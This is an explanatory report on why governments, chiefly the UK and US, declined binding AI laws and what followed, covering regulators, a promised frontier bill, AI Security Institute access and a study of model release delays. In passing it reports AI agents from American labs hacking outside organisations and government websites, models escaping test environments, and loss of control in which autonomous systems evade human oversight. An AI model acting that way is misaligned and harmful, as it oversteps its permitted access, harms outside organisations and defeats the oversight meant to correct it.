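# Governments that chose not to pass binding AI laws: their reasons and what followed

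## What it means to decline an AI law, and the reasons governments give

Deliberate regulatory abstention is a government's stated decision not to adopt binding rules specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). Comprehensive AI laws remain rare. The research firm Cullen International compared 14 jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the European Union (EU), and found such laws in only three. The other eleven had voluntary frameworks, rules for particular sectors, or proposals still under debate. Some of the eleven were still trying to legislate, so not all of them had abstained.

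*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) defines policy inaction as non-intervention on an issue where a government could plausibly have intervened, and sorts it by cause. Calculated inaction is a conscious decision not to act, or not to act now. Ideological inaction follows from a conviction about the proper limits of the state. Inaction is imposed when powerful actors or institutions would block any measure, reluctant when the government lacks the money or the tools, and inadvertent when officials never saw the problem. Abstention covers calculated and ideological inaction, and also reluctant inaction if the government openly gives its lack of means as the reason. McConnell and ’t Hart caution that observers can dispute the motive behind any case of inaction, and that a government's stated reason may not be its actual one.

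### Delay, failed bills and unenforced laws

Abstention, which is easy to confuse with delay, means that no binding rules take effect unless legislators act. The EU, by contrast, delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026 it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The rules will take effect on those dates unless legislators step in again. A bill promised without a date falls between delay and abstention, and it resembles abstention more the longer it goes without one.

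A bill that fails or stalls shows that someone in the legislature wanted a law but could not get it passed. House Bill 934, an AI bill in North Carolina, won favourable reports from two committees in spring 2025 and then went to a third, where it remains, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper that proposes a framework for AI governance. A stalled bill like this is little evidence of what the government as a whole has decided.

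Some laws go unenforced for a time after they take effect. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact for market surveillance. Companies still had a legal duty throughout the year before enforcement, and they knew when the penalties would start.

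### The instruments, and the law that others declined

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce, with a consequence for breach. For example, under the EU provision reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a model developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and codes that a government issues or endorses but nobody is legally obliged to follow. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, listed in the University of Zurich's tracker of national AI policies, is an example.

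A sector regulator is an existing authority for one field that applies its own powers to AI. One example is the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) cites the office's guidance on AI as an example of a regulator adapting to the technology. A horizontal law is one statute that covers AI across all sectors. The best-known example is the EU AI Act.

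The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives examples of each level. Social scoring is banned, recruitment and lending tools must meet strict requirements on testing and human supervision, chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and spam filters face no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most capable or widely used models, whose failures could spread across the whole market, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they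 find and report incidents.

The EU began enforcing its rules for AI models only months ago. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to act on the answers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Governments that declined the European approach before then could judge only the text of the rules, because there was no record of how they worked in practice.

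### Six reasons

The most familiar reason is innovation and competitiveness. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*). The economic argument behind his warning is older than AI. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, poorly designed rules can protect large incumbents, who can afford the lawyers, and can push firms to move to places with fewer rules. Defenders of restraint also point to the 1990s, when US policy shielded the internet from regulation and an industry grew.

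This argument justifies abstention only if the development lost or relocated because of binding rules would outweigh the harm those rules prevent, and if no lighter binding rule could avoid that loss. It also assumes that having no rules doesn't itself hinder innovation, which is doubtful. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations drop AI projects, describes "regulatory flight" from strict jurisdictions, but it also reports that missing guidance and uncertainty about new rules can slow development. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), only 19% of experts on a panel about European AI policy thought the EU's approach was likely to hinder innovation, while 46% thought it unlikely and 36% were neutral. These are opinions, and they predate any enforcement against model developers.

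A second reason governments give is that existing law is enough. Discrimination, fraud and negligence are unlawful whether or not a computer was involved, and the danger of a system depends on where people use it. A medicines regulator knows more about AI in medicines than a new AI agency would. *Between Niti and Nyaya* quotes one person who expected "most of the meat-and-potatoes regulatory decisions" to come from agencies that already regulate each field. The argument holds if, for every serious harm, existing law places a duty on whoever can prevent it and some authority can enforce that duty.

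The UK government accepted this reasoning for the large majority of AI systems, but the same document described a case where it fails. In this hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, who built it on a foreign company's model. The model had learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a qualified woman. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm had the least chance of finding the fault, and the law can seldom be applied to the company that trained the model. The European Commission identifies a similar gap and concludes that existing legislation is "insufficient".

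Some governments say that the technology, or the ethics of its use, is too unsettled to legislate on. A statute has to define what it covers, and a definition written around this year's systems may not cover next year's. Legislators may also be asked to fix in law an answer to a moral question that the public has barely begun to debate. Carvão and colleagues connect the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change. The dilemma is an equally good argument for acting early, though people often cite it in favour of waiting. Waiting makes sense only if the uncertainty will shrink soon enough to be useful and the government will still be able to act when it does.

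Lack of staff and expertise is probably the reason that officials find easiest to defend in private. Enforcing an AI law requires people who can examine a model, read a developer's documentation and defend their decisions in court. If the state cannot hire them, honest companies bear the cost of compliance, others ignore the law, and the public believes in a protection that does not exist. The argument holds only if the state could not enforce even a narrow law, cannot borrow capacity from foreign regulators or outside auditors, and has an alternative that needs fewer experts. Handing AI to existing regulators also takes expertise, which the UK government set aside £10 million to build. If a government trains nobody, the shortage will persist and it can keep citing it as a reason not to legislate.

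One objection to AI laws in countries that import their AI is that no single state can regulate models built elsewhere. A duty on a developer with no office, staff or assets in the country may be unenforceable, and a developer that takes it seriously may withdraw its product. The closest published statement of the premise comes from William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told a US Senate hearing that AI software can travel anywhere "at the press of a button". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) classes his remark among claims that AI is inevitable.

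This reason holds only if the country has no leverage over the developer. The EU has leverage because its Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains, so a developer that ignored it would lose European customers. A country with a small market has much less leverage, but its laws still apply to a domestic hospital or bank that uses the foreign model. The argument is therefore good against duties on developers but weak against duties on users.

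The last of the six reasons is that a patchwork of rules would be worse than none. A company that serves a whole country may face a different definition of AI and different paperwork in every state or province, and this burden falls hardest on small firms. The argument is strongest in federations, where it usually comes with a call for preemption, in which national law displaces state or provincial law. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) sets out the opposing view that states legislating on their own draw unions, technical experts and civil society into working out what AI safety should mean.

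Anyone who cites conflicting local rules as a reason not to legislate must show that the conflicts do more harm than the rules prevent. Even then, the obvious remedy for conflicting local laws is a single national one, so the argument supports having no national law only if such a law is unattainable or would be worse than none. Relying on sector regulators can also produce a patchwork, and the UK government created a central function partly to keep its regulators consistent with one another.

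### "Not now" and "not at all"

A government that declines to pass an AI law may be rejecting one permanently or only for now. A permanent refusal is based on a reason that time will not change, for example that the state should leave a young industry alone or that general law already covers every harm worth covering. If the reason is inherently temporary, such as uncertainty about the technology or a lack of staff, it implies a condition under which the government will reconsider. The innovation argument can support either position, depending on whether the speaker objects only to early rules or to any rules.

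In its 2024 paper, the UK government was unusually explicit that it was postponing AI legislation. It accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found targeted ways to reduce the risk. Before legislating, it would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, judge that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem, and be confident that compulsory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

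Critics can hold a government to these conditions. But the conditions have no deadline or measurable threshold, and the government alone decides whether they are met. Doubt about any one of them is enough to postpone a law, so the delay can last indefinitely.

*The Closing Window* (2026) raises a more basic objection to waiting: governments may lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they agree that restraint is necessary. Nobody knows how far AI hardware can spread before control becomes impossible, or what a system will be able to do until its developer trains it, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it after the threshold has passed. The weight this objection deserves depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If a hiring tool discriminates, a legislature can pass a law next year and courts can compensate the victims, so waiting does real but limited damage.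 If the harm is irreversible, the condition attached to "not now" may be met too late for a law to help.

### What can follow

Voluntary codes usually come first, because they need no legislation. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government asked seven developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. It also warned that competition might pull companies away from the public interest, and that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms built such models. Voluntary commitments are therefore best judged by what companies do when keeping a promise hurts their business. Some governments add testing of their own. Japan, Singapore and India rely on evaluations that the state conducts or publishes,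 and place no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Sector regulators, which have legal powers and can impose penalties, may also take on the work. General-purpose models are difficult for them because one flaw can cause trouble in recruitment and healthcare at once, and no single regulator is responsible for the whole model. It therefore matters whether regulators bring cases or only publish guidance, and whether any case is brought against a developer.

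Court-made law develops as judges apply older statutes and doctrines to new facts. Some supporters of light regulation count on this. The National Taxpayers Union, a US advocacy group, says the British approach is meant to rely partly on English case law, with courts clarifying how existing statutes apply to AI. Judgments are binding, unlike codes, but they come after the harm, settle only the question the parties brought, and depend on somebody having the money and evidence to sue.

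The remaining possibility is reversal, in which a government that declined to legislate later decides to do so. *Between Niti and Nyaya* helps explain why this tends to come late. In the state it studied, the executive could quickly adopt non-binding measures that the public could see. Binding remedies needed legal definitions and statutory authority, and their value would appear mainly after somebody had been harmed. A reversal can happen because the government's own conditions for legislating have been met, or because of an unrelated election or accident. Only in the first case did the stated reason for waiting influence the decision.

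## The United Kingdom: existing regulators and a promised bill that was not introduced

The United Kingdom has no AI law that applies across all sectors. Since March 2023 its governments have left AI to existing regulators, and since July 2024 they have also proposed a narrower law for the companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 no government had introduced that bill.

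### The 2023 white paper

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, a policy statement open to public comment. The government's reply to those comments, published in February 2024 under the same main title, contains the conditions for legislating described above. The white paper asked regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, firms should be open about when and how they use them, the results should be fair, somebody should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and obtain redress. The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because a chatbot that answers questions for a clothing shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

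The principles had no legal force. Ministers wrote that new "rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation" and would make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. After a trial period, and when Parliament had time, they planned to legally require regulators, but not companies, to have due regard to the principles. The government reserved the right to drop this duty if regulators applied the principles well without it.

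In February 2024, after receiving about 400 written responses, the government kept the arrangement and postponed this modest duty. It asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and they did. But it now accepted that a law on the most capable general-purpose models would be necessary at some point.

### A promise without a date

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, it made a weaker promise in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for Parliament. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models. The government listed about 40 bills with the speech, and none was an AI bill.

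Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that a law would come within the following year. It would make AI companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. By June 2025 Kyle was instead planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, for a later session of Parliament, and the government introduced no bill within the promised year. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but bills from individual peers seldom become law without the government's support.

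The promised law would have covered only a few developers and left every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI to the existing regulators. Both main parties therefore had a settled policy of not legislating on AI in general, while the lack of a law on frontier models was, at least officially, temporary.

### One product and four regulators

The regulation of personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or switching contracts for people, shows how the system works in practice. Four regulators share most of the responsibility: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety. In October 2026 they said jointly that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

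On 16 November the heads of the four regulators wrote to ministers that several agents were about to launch in Britain, and that some developers had not approached all the relevant regulators early or openly. The letter contained no new rules. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which draws on two published accounts of the letter, lists what the regulators expect. Before launch, firms must check whether they need authorisation, and must guard against fraud, misleading advice and the sharing of personal data in ways users would not expect. Banks and telecoms companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

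Suppose a British company launches an agent that runs on an American developer's model. The agent reads a customer's email, finds a cheaper broadband contract and pays for it from the customer's bank account. Each regulator can act on part of this.

| Regulator | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Demand information, order a firm to change or stop its use of personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Harm that involves no personal data |
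| CMA | Decide that a firm has broken consumer law, order it to stop and to compensate customers, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Dangers that neither mislead or mistreat consumers nor weaken competition |
| FCA | Refuse or withdraw authorisation, restrict a firm's business, and impose fines with no fixed ceiling | Developers whose own activities need no authorisation, unless the Treasury has designated them as critical suppliers to finance |
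| Ofcom | Fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block it | Under the Online Safety Act as Parliament passed it in 2023, most chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content with each other |

All four regulators have authority over the British company. If the agent starts payments from a bank account, the company probably needs the FCA's permission before launch, so the UK already requires prior approval for some AI products. The other three regulators mostly act after launch.

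The American developer is much harder to regulate. The ICO could act against it over personal data in its training material. But none of the four regulators could order it to test its model for hacking ability before release, or to withdraw a model that is dangerous but breaks no law on data, consumers, finance or online content.

In an earlier case, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap in October 2023 over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The ICO was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. This is good evidence for the British approach, because a regulator with no AI statute got a large company to assess risks more fully. However, the pressure fell on Snap for how it used the model, and it was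 not the ICO's role to judge whether the model itself was safe.

### The human rights committee asks for one law and one regulator

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a wide-ranging AI bill with transparency requirements and an independent regulator to make companies comply, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an opinion article on the committee's report. OpenAI also supported stronger rules.

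This proposal is much broader than Labour's 2024 promise. It would cover users of AI as well as developers, and would make one regulator responsible for a general-purpose model as a whole. That regulator would not replace the FCA or the ICO, because a bank's AI system would still have to comply with financial and data protection law. It would also have to compete with companies for the same few experts. The case for a single regulator is therefore stronger for frontier models, which existing powers do not fully cover, than for products like the broadband agent, where four regulators already have a claim to jurisdiction.

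That month, a government spokesperson publicly warned against assuming that the current rules would always be enough as AI became more capable. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) took this to mean that more rules for frontier developers were possible. The warning was a concession, because one of the main reasons for having no AI statute had been that existing law was adequate. But the spokesperson gave no date and no test for deciding when the framework was no longer sufficient.

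### Narayan's autumn: no bill for its own sake

In the autumn of 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of AI, defended the absence of a bill but promised to legislate if he had to. Pressure had grown after reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers this demand alongside calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

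At the Labour Party conference shortly afterwards, Narayan went further, claiming that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was in effect already banned in Britain. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

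Lawyers consulted for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) disputed the legal part of this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Copyright law also does little to restrict training abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK.

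The models that worry Parliament come from companies in the United States and China, and British people and businesses use them whether or not anyone could lawfully build them in Britain. A ban on domestic training would not make these imported models safer, so Narayan's argument would not address the purpose of the proposed bill even if he were right about the law.

By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a London speech, and he told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The accompanying announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), set out plans to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and to look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.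 It also described loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight, as a risk to hospitals and utilities. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough.

The government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026) interprets the clause far more broadly and opposes it in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In Smith's reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and the government could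 then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

If Smith is right, the government had already asked Parliament for a power to demand tests from foreign developers, but only from those whose models support essential services. Either way, the clause would not bind any developer until ministers had consulted and made regulations under it. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

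### An agreement through the G20

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has focused more on diplomacy than on a domestic bill. In September he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the pitch as that of an honest broker.

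Burnham's case became more urgent on 30 November, when he answered questions from senior MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee. He read from a letter sent to him the day before by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute's scientists wrote that developers had begun to rely on AI in creating new models, that there was evidence of faster progress as a result, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually improve itself with no human involvement (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026, published the same day). Burnham responded that countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

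The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham has also kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the talks finish.

The G20 plan could make a British law easier to pass, but it is a poor substitute for one. An agreement that included the United States and China would address the main weakness of any British law, which is that the developers are elsewhere. But it would take time, since Britain's presidency lasts through 2027 and frontier models now change within months. G20 declarations are also political commitments that no court enforces. If the compact required independent checks, each country would still have to decide what happens to a developer that refuses them, and in Britain that would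 probably require an Act of Parliament.

### The access argument

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the fullest case against a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026, in an interview on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He rejected a legal duty on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had called for such access the day before, comparing it with the safety assessments that aircraft and medicines go through.

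The UK business secretary argued that taking a regulatory or legal step would be counterproductive if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models", as quoted in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). He pointed out that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, adding that "this is not something any one country could pass a law for". He also argued that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away.

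The argument has four steps. Britain depends on models that other countries build. A British law would make releasing them there more expensive or slower. Some developers would therefore release them late or not at all. Britain would be less safe as a result, because defenders need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Smith illustrates the last step with a serious flaw in the programming language PHP, which came to light in October 2026 and which researchers found with the help of OpenAI's tools. A country that got those tools months late would be patching its systems while attackers elsewhere already had the tools.

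The first and last steps are sound. Britain has no developer of frontier general-purpose models under its own control, and access to strong models matters for defence. The argument therefore depends on the middle two steps, which concern how much a law would cost developers and how they would respond.

Reynolds also failed to distinguish a law to slow down AI development from a law that makes testing a condition of sale. The first would be futile if only Britain passed it, because the training happens abroad. The second would control what companies sell in Britain, which Parliament does all the time. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Metreweli's comparison with medicines supports Byrne, because the UK requires approval for drugs from foreign companies and still gets them. The comparison also partly supports Reynolds, since a separate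 national approval can leave a medium-sized market waiting longer than a large one.

This argument applies mainly to duties that foreign developers must meet before release. Like any argument based on dependence on foreign models, it is a weak objection to duties on domestic users, and so to much of the human rights committee's proposal.

#### What happened to products in the EU

In 2024 Apple, OpenAI and Meta each delayed AI features in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delay to the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms, OpenAI's to the AI Act, and Meta's to data protection law. The firm expected the delays to be short. OpenAI's advanced voice feature reached the EU in October 2024, within weeks of its wider release, and Apple's AI features came to EU iPhones in spring 2025, several months after their US launch.

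The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's US release date with its dates in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of any gap.

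| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked highest at the time | one, of 71 days | none |

These figures support Reynolds on one point, that regulation sometimes keeps models out of a market. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Smith cites the same study to argue that regulatory friction is already slowing Britain's access to models.

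The figures are much less alarming on Reynolds's central concern, losing access to frontier models. In eight years, the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use that model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. Delays have also become rarer. The researchers found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company released a model to the public in the United States but delayed it in the EU or the UK.

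Most of the delays came from data protection law, especially over the use of personal data in training, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The UK has broadly similar data protection law, and 7% of releases were late or missing there even though it had no AI statute. The researchers think the UK did better than the EU because the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If so, clear rules and a helpful regulator do more for access than the absence of an AI statute.

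The study can't settle the question. Its data end before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and developers that risked no fine had little reason to hold anything back. The study also has no example of the law Reynolds was rejecting, a duty to let independent experts test a model before release. Such a duty might cause longer delays than data protection law if the tester were slow, or almost none if testing happened during the weeks when developers already run their own safety checks. The study's judgements about causes also rest on public information, which includes explanations from companies with an interest in blaming regulators.

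Threats to leave are weaker evidence than actual delays. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a developer might accept a condition from the EU that it would refuse from Britain. The risk of refusal is greatest for a British rule that differs from everyone else's. A British law that accepted the evaluations the EU already requires would add little to a developer's costs.

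Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. The GovAI researchers report that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. They conclude that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Avoiding legislation does not give the British government any control over that policy.

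### How the AI Security Institute gets its access

Officials also fear that AISI, which tests models for the state, could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This worry is more specific than Reynolds's and in some ways stronger, because AISI has no power to demand a model.

AISI's access to models began with a promise by leading developers, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to work with governments on testing models before and after release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to access before release. Later that year AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was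 evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI's access now depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

Developers have reason to cooperate with AISI because they learn something useful from a free examination by experts. Its staff know a great deal about dangerous capabilities such as hacking, where two of OpenAI's tools recently passed the institute's hardest test. But if a bad result could lead to a ban or a fine, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to share less and to argue over every finding. So the officials' fear is reasonable if the new law leaves access voluntary but penalises bad results. If the law made access compulsory, a developer could avoid that risk only by giving up the British market.

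A weakness of the present system is that a developer can shorten the time for testing, limit what the testers see or stop cooperating, and the government could respond only by complaining in public or passing the law that it says would be counterproductive. Under the conditions that the government set in 2024, doubt about whether all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures was supposed to count in favour of legislation. Ministers who make the access argument use the same doubt as a reason not to legislate, because in fearing that companies would withdraw from testing they admit that little keeps those companies involved.

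AISI's funding is a further limit. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that Metreweli contrasted the institute's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and buildings that don't need safety testing. But a legal duty to submit every frontier model for testing would achieve little if the institute could not examine the models quickly, and a backlog would cause the delay that Reynolds fears.

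Parliament could let AISI continue to test models and advise developers in confidence, while another body enforced a duty to provide access and report serious incidents. Britain has a roughly similar split in aviation, where one organisation investigates accidents without assigning blame and another licenses airlines. Some developers would still worry that findings might pass from one body to the other, so Parliament would have to specify in law which findings the testers must disclose, such as evidence of an immediate danger to the public.

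## The United States: federal restraint and state laws

In July 1997 the Clinton White House set out its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, an internet policy that closely resembles today's federal policy on AI. The private sector would lead, industry would regulate itself wherever possible, and governments would avoid undue restrictions. In a directive printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), Bill Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act. In 1998 Congress extended the restraint to the states by barring them from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years.

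### Revoking the Biden order

Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI policy, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes Joe Biden's October 2023 order as applying primarily to government. But the order also used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers of very large models tell the government about their training plans, their security and their safety test results. This was the closest the federal government had come to a binding rule for frontier models.

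Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered "America's global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

The White House gave its fullest reasons in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It claimed that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. Neither document includes an estimate of what the requirements cost or an example of a product they delayed. The White House also accused Biden of imposing "government control" over AI development, which is an exaggeration, because a developer that had to report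 its test results could still release the model.

### The race argument

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. According to the plan, the United States is in a race for global dominance, and the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan therefore calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The phrase "at this early stage" suggests that the administration was only postponing regulation, but it gave no condition for reconsidering. The introduction mentions competitors without naming them, but the plan later names China in proposals to counter its influence in international bodies and to enforce export controls on AI chips.

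The race argument is stronger than the ordinary argument about innovation, because if a rule slowed American companies, the country could lose its lead over a military rival as well as some economic growth. But it also assumes that the rule would slow development enough to matter and that the rival accepts no similar burden. The second assumption is doubtful, because China has required security assessments of many chatbots since August 2023 before companies offer them to the public. Whether the first holds depends on the rule. Filing a report takes a few employees some days, while a ban on training runs above a certain size could stop a company from competing at all.

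The administration objected to binding rules on private AI development, but it still sought some influence over AI companies. Under the plan, federal agencies would evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The government would also use its purchasing power to influence the models' output, by buying language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias".

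One instruction in the plan weakens the claim that existing law is enough. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, was to review all the investigations it had begun under Biden and try to change or cancel past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed but false customer reviews. When a government relies on existing law instead of an AI statute, the protection depends on its willingness to enforce that law against AI companies.

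The plan told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, though it also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Tech Policy Press called this a "soft moratorium" because Congress had just refused to pass a real one.

### How preemption works, and the vote of 99 to 1

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also explicitly bar states from regulating a subject. It can set a floor, a national minimum that states can exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from adding requirements. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and a president cannot override state law by executive order alone.

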